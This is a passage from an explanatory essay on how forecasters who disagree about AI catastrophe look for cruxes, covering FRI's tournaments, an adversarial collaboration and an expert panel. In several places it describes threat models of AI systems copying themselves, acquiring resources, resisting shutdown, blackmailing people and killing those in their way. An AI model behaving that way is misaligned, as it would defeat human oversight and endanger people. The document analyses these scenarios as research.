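Ana and Ben currently disagree by 0.46 bits. If they differ only about whether C will happen, the VOD is 0.46 bits, or 100% of the maximum. If they differ only about what C would imply, their expected disagreement after learning whether C happened is 0.67 bits, so the VOD is −0.21 bits, or about −44%.

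### Whose P(C)?

Ana and Ben have the same P(C) in the second case, but most pairs don't. VOI uses the person's own P(C). For VOD, Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two people's P(C) values by taking the geometric mean of their odds.

One pair in their study, Blake and Yael (both aliases), shows how much this choice matters. The crux was whether, by the end of 2030, evaluators would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Blake, a skeptic, gave this a 15% chance, and Yael, who was concerned, gave it 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds (0.176 and 0.460) is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22%.

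Blake's forecast of catastrophe was about 0.2% whether or not evaluators found these abilities. Yael's was 22.9%, and would rise to 30.5% if evaluators found them or fall to 19.4% if they didn't. With a combined P(C), the probability that evaluators find the abilities, of 22%, the expected disagreement falls by 5.3%. With Blake's lower P(C), it would fall by about 10%, because Blake expects Yael's forecast to drop. With Yael's P(C) of 31.5%, it would hardly change, because Yael's forecast already takes that probability into account.

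A convergent crux can therefore still move people further apart. If the evaluators find these abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael will grow from 23 percentage points to 30. The crux counts as convergent because that outcome is less likely than the alternative.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a divergent crux with another pair, Riley and Claire. The question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. Riley, who was concerned, put the probability of catastrophe at 30%, and would lower it to 15% if the researchers changed their minds or raise it to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, put it at one in a billion and would keep that estimate either way. Riley gave the researchers a 20% chance of changing their minds and Claire gave them 1%, which combine to about 5%. The case where Riley becomes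 more worried therefore gets about 95% of the weight, and the expected disagreement rises by 10.3%. If Riley's 20% were used for both forecasters, the expected disagreement would stay almost the same.

In both pairs, nearly all the movement comes from the concerned person. The crux is convergent if the skeptic thinks good news is more likely than the concerned person does, and divergent if the skeptic thinks it is less likely.

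Rosenberg and colleagues also calculate how much each group should expect the other to learn, by combining one group's P(C) with the other group's conditional forecasts. For the question about AI systems copying themselves, the skeptics' median VOI is about 120 times higher when calculated with the concerned group's P(C) than with their own. The concerned group should therefore expect the skeptics to learn much more from the answer than the skeptics expect to learn.

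### Can people who are far apart share one large crux?

Rosenberg and colleagues argue that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would greatly reduce the disagreement, because if such a question existed, "they would already disagree less."

This doesn't follow logically. Their own report includes a made-up pair, Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%, for whom resolving one crux would remove 99.3% of the disagreement. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives this growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They can't settle this now because the evidence doesn't exist yet. The argument works better for cruxes that people can already investigate, since Alice and Bob would probably have looked up the answer if they could.

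There is a better reason to expect large cruxes to be rare. If two people agree on both conditional forecasts, the gap between their forecasts of U is:

(difference in P(C)) × (P(U given C) − P(U given not C))

The second factor can't be larger than 1, so the two people must disagree about C by at least as many percentage points as they disagree about U. For Ana and Ben, a 17-point gap on U required a 45-point gap on C. An event in the next few years could explain a 25-point gap on catastrophe by 2100 only if the two people's probabilities for that event differed by at least 25 points and they agreed on what it would imply. In an earlier FRI tournament, experts and superforecasters often made similar short-term forecasts about AI but disagreed about extinction. When people's short-term forecasts are that similar, a single near-term crux can't explain much of their disagreement about extinction.

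This doesn't rule out several smaller cruxes that add up. Testing that would require forecasts conditional on combinations of answers, which participants in FRI's study didn't give.

### What a rationale can't supply

Rationales are a good place to find candidate cruxes. In the two-sentence rationale for the 2% forecast on the North Korea talks, an obvious candidate is whether Kim would signal before the deadline that he was willing to discuss nuclear weapons.

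But the text doesn't contain the numbers needed to value this crux. Perhaps the forecaster gave such a signal a 1% chance and would have raised the forecast to 5% if it came, which would make the crux worth 0.2% of the maximum. Or perhaps they gave it a 10% chance and would have raised the forecast to 15%, which would make the crux worth 25% of the maximum. The two sentences fit both cases equally well.

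The conditional probabilities therefore have to come from the forecasters themselves. McCaslin and colleagues first interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, about which events would change their estimates of AI risk, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. In a separate step, they asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how it would change their forecasts.

Asking forecasters how they would update can show that a plausible crux has no value for one of them. In *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public dataset from the study of disagreement, a skeptic called Eve put the probability of catastrophe at 3%. Eve gave a 15% chance that a question about deadly cyberattacks and the use of AI in the most expensive attacks would resolve yes, but would have stayed at 3% if it did, so the question has a VOI of zero for Eve.

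Conditional forecasts are difficult, and the answers can be unstable. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the concerned group twice about a scenario in which AI causes two disasters, the second worse than the first. When participants spent about ten minutes on the question, their median forecast of catastrophe given these disasters was 37%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, below their starting forecast. The scenario therefore raised the median forecast in the short version and lowered it in the longer one. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

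People can also answer the same question with different events in mind. If the question is about an AI system that resists being shut down, a worried forecaster may imagine one that fights off governments, while a skeptic imagines one that only technically meets the definition. They will appear to disagree about what C implies, although they might react the same way to any particular incident. More precise wording reduces this problem but can't remove it.

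A conditional forecast, P(U given C), reflects everything that C would reveal about the world, not just what C would cause. Someone might think that strict AI laws would reduce the risk but still be more worried in a world that had passed them, because governments would probably have acted only after something alarming. The conditional forecast is the right quantity for calculating the value of information (VOI), but it doesn't show whether the person thinks the laws are a good idea.

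Finally, people may not change their minds as they predict. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts. Yet during the two months of the study, three of them lowered their forecasts because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously. Researchers can check for this by asking the same people again after a crux resolves, but they can check only one of the two conditional forecasts, because C either happens or doesn't.

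## What happened when people who disagree about AI risk looked for cruxes together?

FRI has run two projects that brought people worried about AI together with more skeptical forecasters, and the two sides were still far apart at the end of both. In the second project, participants also searched for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Resolving the best one they found would close only about 5% of a typical gap on average.

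### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Specialists and superforecasters gave probabilities for threats to humanity and explained their reasons. They forecast first alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team reviewed another team's forecasts and could revise its own. Participants had incentives to share their most persuasive arguments.

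Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the difference was smaller.

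Neither side changed its views much over four months of discussion. The groups often agreed about the near future, so they had few disagreements to test. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030 (AI systems reached that standard in 2025), but this difference is far too small to explain the eightfold gap between their estimates of extinction risk.

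Karger and colleagues argue that the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as probability theory recommends. They suggest it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

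The evidence fits this explanation, but also a simpler one. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable than people would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100.

Rosenberg and colleagues quote critics who blamed the tournament itself, complaining that few of the experts knew much about machine learning, that discussion tailed off, and that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk. FRI designed its next project partly to test these complaints.

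### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to try to find and test the source of their disagreement. FRI ran this one in April and May 2023, released its report in March 2024, and published a version in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

In the XPT, the 11 skeptics had all put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 below 1%, and their rationales had impressed FRI or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. To find 11 concerned participants, FRI began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. It wanted people who would put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10% and could explain why.

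| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean forecast at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean forecast at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |

The gap between the medians shrank by five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six were responding to the new political interest in AI risk that followed GPT-4's release. A fourth cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. A fifth had come to think that AI might take over without causing an existential catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason.

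The skeptics hardly moved as a group. Five raised their forecasts for substantive reasons, one corrected a typo and four lowered theirs. Their median rose slightly, while their mean fell. FRI had no comparison group that followed the news for two months without taking part, so it is hard to tell how much of this small convergence came from the discussion.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement: the two sides hadn't engaged properly, or they had different short-term expectations, different long-term expectations, or different worldviews.

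### Did they understand each other?

FRI tried hard to get participants to engage with each other's views. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views before looking for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when written discussions became combative. The skeptics read a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history, and most attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk.

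At the end, participants named the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group said the skeptics' best arguments were that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The skeptics gave the same arguments themselves. They were also mostly accurate about the concerned group's arguments, citing faster progress than expected, competition that discourages caution, and the technical difficulty of alignment (making an AI system's goals match what people want).

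A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its first argument, that survival would require many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely. The omission is important because this argument reverses the skeptics' own favourite one.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that poor engagement explains the disagreement. Karger was firmer in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that the researchers could reject this explanation but that readers might disagree. He asked whether critics thought people would have agreed after 1,000 hours, and saw no evidence that they would.

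There isn't much evidence that the groups would still disagree after engaging more deeply with each other's arguments. The median concerned participant spent about four hours a week on the project, including forecasting, and being able to repeat an argument doesn't show that someone has seriously considered it. But if simple misunderstanding were the main problem, the groups should have moved closer as their understanding improved, and they mostly didn't.

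### Would events by 2030 settle it?

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and asked four questions in a longer version that took about an hour.

The strongest convergent crux was the earlier question about whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown. FRI paired every skeptic with every concerned participant, which made 121 pairs. The METR question, in its short or long version, was the best convergent crux for 49 pairs, and no other question was best for more than seven. For Blake and Yael, the pair with the median result, learning the answer would reduce the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average.

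Most of the expected convergence comes from concerned participants slightly lowering their forecasts of catastrophe if 2030 ends without the finding. The median concerned participant gave the finding a 25% chance, and would lower their forecast of catastrophe from 25% to about 23% if it didn't come by then. The median skeptic gave it a 1% chance, and would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if it did.

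Concerned participants also disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some would be more worried because dangerous AI would be closer than they had thought. Others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time, and one thought the two effects might cancel out.

As of late 2026, evaluators could still report these abilities at any time, but the question can't resolve "no" until 31 December 2030, four years away. A "no" accounts for most of the expected convergence.

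### Each side had its own cruxes

The questions that mattered to one group mostly didn't matter to the other. The table gives the median value of information (VOI) of several questions resolving by 2030, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Will the median XPT superforecaster put AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more? | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Will evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 0.90% | 1.35% |
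| Will top superforecasters be over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100? | 0.45% | 0% |
| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 0% | 2.43% |
| Will two major powers be officially at war for at least a year? | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| Will there be a widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment? | 0.01% | 1.51% |
| Will US economic growth average 4% or more from 2023 to 2030? | 0% | 0% |
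| Will the US government require testing before AI systems are deployed? | 0% | 0% |

The skeptics' next questions after the superforecasters' opinions were mostly about physical danger and AI systems behaving badly. They wanted to know whether anything could kill everyone, whether an AI would swing an election by itself, and whether developers would have to shut down a system that was seeking power. The concerned group cared more about whether researchers were solving alignment. They also thought a war between major powers would be very bad news. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that this might be because war would push governments to invest heavily in AI.

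For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this reflects evidence more than conformity. If people whose judgment you trust become much more worried, they have probably learned something that would worry you too. The median skeptic wouldn't change their forecast at all if alignment researchers became less worried. One skeptic, Gus, explained that these researchers think so differently from skeptics that a change in their views might not be a reason for skeptics to change theirs.

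These values are small, and with only 11 people in each group, many of the rankings are unreliable. Each person's best question scored higher, with a median of 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics. But these figures are probably too high, because the highest of more than thirty rough guesses tends to be an overestimate.

### Why economic growth was a poor crux

The researchers expected the question about US economic growth to matter more than it did, because people often argue about AI's effect on the economy. It was one of six questions that had no value for the median person in either group. More than half of each group didn't think it was relevant to AI risk. Some pointed out that 4% growth wouldn't be very surprising, since the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. Slightly faster growth also doesn't show whether AI is dangerous.

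A more extreme version did matter to the concerned group. FRI asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median skeptic 2%. The highest forecast among the skeptics, 11.2%, was below the lowest among the concerned participants, 15%. For the concerned group, the question was worth 8.9% of the maximum, more than any question resolving by 2030.

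Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that an AI system powerful enough to transform the economy could also cause a disaster. Others thought that if people had managed to put such a system to work, they must have learned to control it. The question was therefore a divergent crux for the median pair: learning the answer would increase their disagreement by about 5% on average.

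The skeptics were more optimistic than the concerned group about AI in mathematics, giving it a 20% chance of solving novel problems by 2030, compared with 10%. They were much more doubtful about robots and about AI writing better AI software without being asked. That makes it less surprising that ordinary benchmark progress did so little to separate the groups.

### Do they mainly disagree about when?

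The two groups almost agreed on how likely "powerful AI" is to arrive by 2100. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

FRI asked both groups when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

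The skeptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. Even AI that could do 95% of mental work might leave important tasks to people, much as self-driving cars long struggled with unusual situations. Robots might improve more slowly than software, and an AI without control of the physical world would have limited power. People might also decide not to use powerful AI after building it. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% from the concerned group.

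The concerned group expected the later steps to go much faster. They thought that AI as capable as humans would soon speed up AI research, and that it wouldn't need robots because it could act through computer systems or through people it had paid or blackmailed.

FRI also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and average life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10.

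| When the first bad outcome happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(The skeptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each one is a separate median.)

The skeptics therefore put the chance of at least one of these outcomes at about 30%, and the concerned group put it at about 40%. Several skeptics objected to the idea that they weren't worried. Gus wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

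The two groups may agree less than this suggests, because they may have had different disasters in mind. For AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the medians were 0.02% for the skeptics and 12% for the concerned group. For human misuse of AI causing a large drop in well-being, the skeptics were more worried, at 4% against 2%. Adding these outcomes together hides the disagreement about extinction. Also, nobody has shown that people can forecast a thousand years ahead.

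Timing can't fully explain the disagreement, because the groups also had different views about what a powerful AI would want. Many concerned participants expected instrumental convergence, meaning that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Such a system might kill people who were in its way, even if it had nothing against them. The skeptics accepted that this was possible but saw no reason to think it likely. Blake compared humans to cockroaches and asked who would bother to hunt down every last one.

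The survey shows that both groups expect very capable AI this century but disagree about how quickly it would gain power and whether it would have a reason to use that power against people. This is more useful than saying that the groups have different long-term expectations, which comes close to restating the disagreement, since a forecast for 2100 is itself a long-term expectation.

### Do they reason differently?

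Rosenberg and colleagues also argue that the groups have different worldviews. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what has often happened when a more intelligent species arrives. For example, most continents lost large mammals after humans reached them. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But the skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group thought it was that humans would survive alongside something much smarter.

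A concerned participant called Teshi said that skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive.

Suppose extinction requires six things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance. The risk is then 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Suppose instead that survival requires six things to go right, each with an 80% chance. The chance of survival is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so the risk is 74%. Each calculation looks reasonable by itself, but it is correct only if every step is necessary and every probability takes the earlier steps into account. Another route to extinction would make the skeptics' answer too low, and another route to survival would make the concerned group's answer too high.

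The XPT provides some evidence that the two groups differ on more than AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people's beliefs about different risks were correlated, which could reflect a general view of how fragile the world is. The skeptics also spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they may have been more conscientious, but this is only a guess because the sample was 22 people.

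"Worldview" is a vague word that may become a label for whatever the other explanations leave out. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts disagreements more specifically, into those about definitions, facts, causes and moral values. Values seem to have mattered least in FRI's study, since several skeptics thought their own forecasts were high enough to justify serious action. Most of what the researchers call worldview is disagreement about causes, such as whether greater intelligence leads to control, or about what should count as evidence.

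### How much can 22 people show?

Some readers took the study as a sign that the arguments for AI risk are weak, because careful forecasters had spent 80 hours on them without being persuaded. Others replied in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's post that the institute had chosen these forecasters for their skepticism. Failing to persuade them is much weaker evidence than failing to persuade superforecasters picked at random.

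One commenter, a superforecaster who had taken part in the XPT, replied that the superforecasters there had not been chosen for their views on AI and hadn't changed their minds either. This is a fair point, but the later project had better, more intensive discussion than the XPT and a narrower group, so the two results don't combine neatly. FRI hasn't tried intensive discussion with people who start without a firm view, who would be the most informative participants.

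The skeptics' forecasting records don't settle the matter either. Those records came mostly from geopolitical questions that closed within months, and several concerned participants also had strong records on short-term questions. FRI recruited most of the concerned group through its funder and the effective altruism community, so that group may not represent AI experts in general.

Other objections concern the wording of the questions. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post found the focus on extinction misleading, because they thought extremely bad outcomes were about five times as likely. FRI had partly anticipated this objection by asking about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The gap between the two groups was smaller on that question but still large, with medians of 1% for the skeptics and 32% for the concerned group.

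The same commenter objected more strongly to the question about when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future. Such a replacement might include a world in which people happily follow the advice of trustworthy AI, or one in which they gradually merge with machines. Two people could therefore give dates centuries apart while expecting similar events. This may explain some of the 405-year gap, although the skeptics' comments about slow adoption and robotics suggest that much of it is real disagreement.

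Even the best crux is ambiguous. Another reader asked whether an AI would count as avoiding shutdown if it rented space from several cloud companies and restarted itself whenever one copy went down. Breaking into secure private computing clusters would be much harder. If evaluators report the easier ability in 2029, the skeptics may say it isn't what they meant.

Readers also disagreed about the claim that concerned people trust long theoretical arguments more than skeptics do. One said this couldn't count as a worldview unless concerned people also trusted such arguments on other subjects. If they did so only for AI, it might be special pleading. Another thought they relied on such arguments because of the position they had to defend. Skeptics can point out that AI has never wiped anyone out, while people who expect a break with the past have to explain why it would happen.

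A third reader accepted this but replied that it doesn't make the arguments any better, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. That is a sensible starting assumption, but the case for concern can be short. One participant, Wesley, said that people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, seem to be making progress, and don't know how to control what it would want. The study can't show which reader is right because it covered only one subject. FRI suggests testing whether the same people also trust theoretical arguments in other debates, and whether those who do make better or worse forecasts.

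### Getting cruxes from experts one at a time

Researchers can look for cruxes without a debate by interviewing people separately. In the conditional trees study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed each of their 24 participants for about an hour. Interviewers first asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. They then usually asked for a series of warning signs at three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, and how much each sign would change the forecast. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

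The researchers used forecasts from eight superforecasters to compare 13 of the questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 had a higher average value than every question from the websites. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = .025).

The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. It was worth 6.3% of the maximum on average. The next best, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year or keeping at least 5% of its voting-age citizens out of a national election.

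These percentages aren't directly comparable with those from the adversarial collaboration, although they look better. McCaslin and colleagues report means, which one or two high values can raise considerably, while the adversarial collaboration's figures are medians. It was also easy to do better than the questions on forecasting websites, because people don't write those to be informative about extinction. And the superforecasters spent no more than a minute on each forecast.

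In both studies, superforecasters found questions about concrete harm more informative, while experts put more weight on alignment. Questions about AI harms made up 20% of the interview set but only 7% of the website set, so forecasting sites may be neglecting the kind of evidence that would do most to change skeptics' minds.

Interviews are a good way to collect candidate cruxes, but they don't show whether two people would agree about them. They are also labor-intensive, so the researchers recommend shorter interviews that produce only one or two finished questions each, and suggest that language models could do some of the work.

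### Do other adversarial collaborations change minds?

Adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't usually end with one side giving in either. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects, mostly in psychology and related fields. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Many said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. One scholar said that people become a little more open-minded but don't change their minds much.

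These figures are probably too favourable. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and everyone who took part came from a project that was published or close to it, so people who gave up after a bitter argument are missing. The answers are also self-reported, and "changed my mind" could mean almost anything. By a loose standard, FRI's participants changed their minds too, since 15 of the 22 deliberately revised their forecasts, though most of them didn't move far towards the other side.

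A more important difference from FRI's project is that scholars in the survey mostly ran experiments together, which gave them new results to respond to. One team discovered that a decision in its own analysis had caused part of the conflict with an existing model. FRI's participants had only each other's arguments and the news during those eight weeks. Even an open-minded skeptic might have had little reason to change their mind, having already heard most of the arguments in the XPT.

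New data don't always help, though. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* reports an experiment from an adversarial collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness. It explains that researchers may end up testing something peripheral because they need tests on which every theory makes a prediction. A theory's supporters may also need extra assumptions to get a prediction from it, and then have little confidence in the result.

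Questions about AI that resolve by 2030 have a similar problem. Both sides can forecast them, but the skeptics mostly expect the danger to come long after 2030, and a concerned person can explain a quiet few years by saying AI isn't yet powerful enough to be dangerous.

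## What do rationales show about why AI timelines differ?

People who expect fast AI progress and those who expect slow progress often cite the same evidence in their rationales but disagree about what will follow from it. Some also interpret the same question differently. Rationales rarely show which reason matters most to a forecast, so a common reason isn't necessarily a crux.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

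The main evidence comes from FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed the same people about AI roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

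Each survey has five or six questions. For a quantity, such as the share of work hours in which people use AI, panelists give 25th, 50th and 75th percentile values, as in FRI's Team Dynamics experiment. For a yes-or-no event, they give a probability. They also write a rationale for each forecast. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and there are prizes for accurate forecasts and good rationales.

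The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Experts' rationales averaged 92 words, which is long for a forecasting rationale but only enough for a few reasons.

The experts who took part differed somewhat from those FRI invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues adjusted for this by giving some people's answers more weight. This hardly changed the results, but weighting can't correct for differences the researchers didn't record.

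### How the researchers analysed the rationales

The three surveys produced 1.7 million words of rationales. Experts and superforecasters wrote just over 600,000 of them, and the public wrote the rest. For each question, Murphy and colleagues compared the rationales behind high and low forecasts, listed the main differences, and illustrated them with quotations.

They don't say in their description of the method whether people or a language model chose these themes, or whether anyone checked the themes independently. People and language models together judge the rationales for prizes, but that is a separate task. They also use words like "many" and "a few" instead of counts, so readers can't tell whether a theme appeared in 20% or 70% of the high forecasters' rationales.

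The process was clearer for two open-ended questions about what AI systems can't do well. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's launch post, a team member says they listed the most common answers and used the list for a forecasting question in the next survey. But the instructions had told panelists that they were likely to win a $200 prize for an important limitation that few others mentioned. Offering that prize was a good way to collect ideas, but it made the answers a poor measure of how common each idea was.

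### Reasons for high and low forecasts

The table gives experts' forecasts on six questions with some of the reasons on each side. The middle half leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of experts. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize.

| Question | Typical expert | Middle half | Reasons for high forecasts | Reasons for low forecasts |
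|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 75% | 60% to 90% | Scores have risen quickly, and reasoning models are new | Progress will flatten, and good training data is scarce |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 20% | 10% to 40% | Waymo is more than doubling its rides every year | Each new city needs separate work, and snow is a problem |
| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% | The head of Google DeepMind said it was close to solving one | The problems need new concepts that current AI can't produce |
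| Change in US white-collar jobs, 2025 to 2030 | +2% | −4% to +5% | New technology usually changes jobs more than it destroys them | AI suits office work, and companies are already laying people off |
| Share of new US drug sales from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 25% | 10% to 50% | AI speeds up drug design, and early trials have gone well | Approval is slow, and later trials have gone no better than usual |
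| Share of the panel that will call AI progress "rapid" at the end of 2030 | 23% | 10% to 30% | AI can do longer and longer tasks, and may speed up its own development | Energy, data, reliability and robotics will hold it back |

(The typical expert is the median, except in the last row, which gives the mean.)

Forecasters disagree about FrontierMath mostly because they extrapolate from past scores differently. The best score had risen from about 1% to 19% in less than a year. One forecaster expected the gains to speed up as scores approached 50%, while others thought the fastest progress was already over. A year of scores can't settle this, because the scores can look much the same over that period whether the rise is just beginning or already half over.

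The question about driverless taxis is similar, but one forecaster showed their arithmetic. Waymo had about 1,500 cars and planned to have 3,500 by 2026. If the fleet kept growing 2.3-fold each year, it would have 104,000 cars by the end of 2030 and provide 18% of US ride-hailing trips. Under the same assumptions, growth of 1.5-fold a year after 2026 would result in about 18,000 cars and 3% of trips. The growth rate is therefore a good candidate for a crux, and anyone can check it each year. Few of the published rationales are this precise.

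Forecasters can give a low forecast without expecting slow AI progress. The median expert thought AI would use 7% of US electricity in 2030. Some who gave lower figures thought companies would build data centres abroad because of the cost and political difficulty of building in the US. That would reduce AI's share of US electricity without slowing AI down.

Which group expects faster progress can also depend on the date. The public's median forecast for AI-discovered drugs' share of sales was higher than the experts' for 2027 (2.5% against 1.6%) but lower for 2040 (15% against 25%). The most common reason for low forecasts, that approval takes more than ten years, is strong for 2027 but weak for 2040. Describing someone as expecting fast or slow progress on this question makes little sense without naming a year.

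### How much do experts disagree, and how much are they unsure?

Pooling all the experts' forecasts gives a wide range of possible outcomes, partly because experts disagree with each other and partly because each of them is unsure. Murphy and colleagues separate the two with a standard rule:

Total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's mean forecasts

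Suppose two experts' forecasts centre on 10% and 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average variance within the forecasts, which measures uncertainty, is 10², or 100. Each centre is 10 points from their average of 20%, so the variance between the forecasts, which measures disagreement, is also 100. Uncertainty and disagreement each account for half of the total variance.

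Across all the questions on which experts gave a range, uncertainty within each expert's forecast accounted for 49% of the variance in the pooled forecast, and disagreement between experts accounted for 51%. So even if finding cruxes helped experts settle all their disagreements, without making any of them surer, the standard deviation of the pooled forecast would fall by only about 30%, since √0.49 is 0.7.

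The split between forecasters' own uncertainty and their disagreement with each other varies with the question and the date. For the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance in experts' forecasts for 2025 but 53% for 2030, with disagreement making up the rest. Across questions, disagreement accounted for 63% of the variance in the public's forecasts.

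These percentages are approximate because the researchers had only three values from each person and had to fit a curve to estimate how much probability people gave to extreme outcomes. The calculation also counts differences in how people read a question as disagreement about AI.

Experts may also be underconfident or overconfident in their own ranges, and one early result suggests that they underestimate the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey about a test of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and that earlier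 models had together solved three, so GPT-5.2's five was a smaller advance than the percentages suggest.

Experts' professions explain little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, and found a statistically significant difference in only 32, not many more than the 20 or so expected by chance. Forecasting skill didn't explain much among the public either. The correlations between people's LEAP forecasts and their accuracy on earlier questions were between −.20 and .27.

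### Progress, or the effects of progress?

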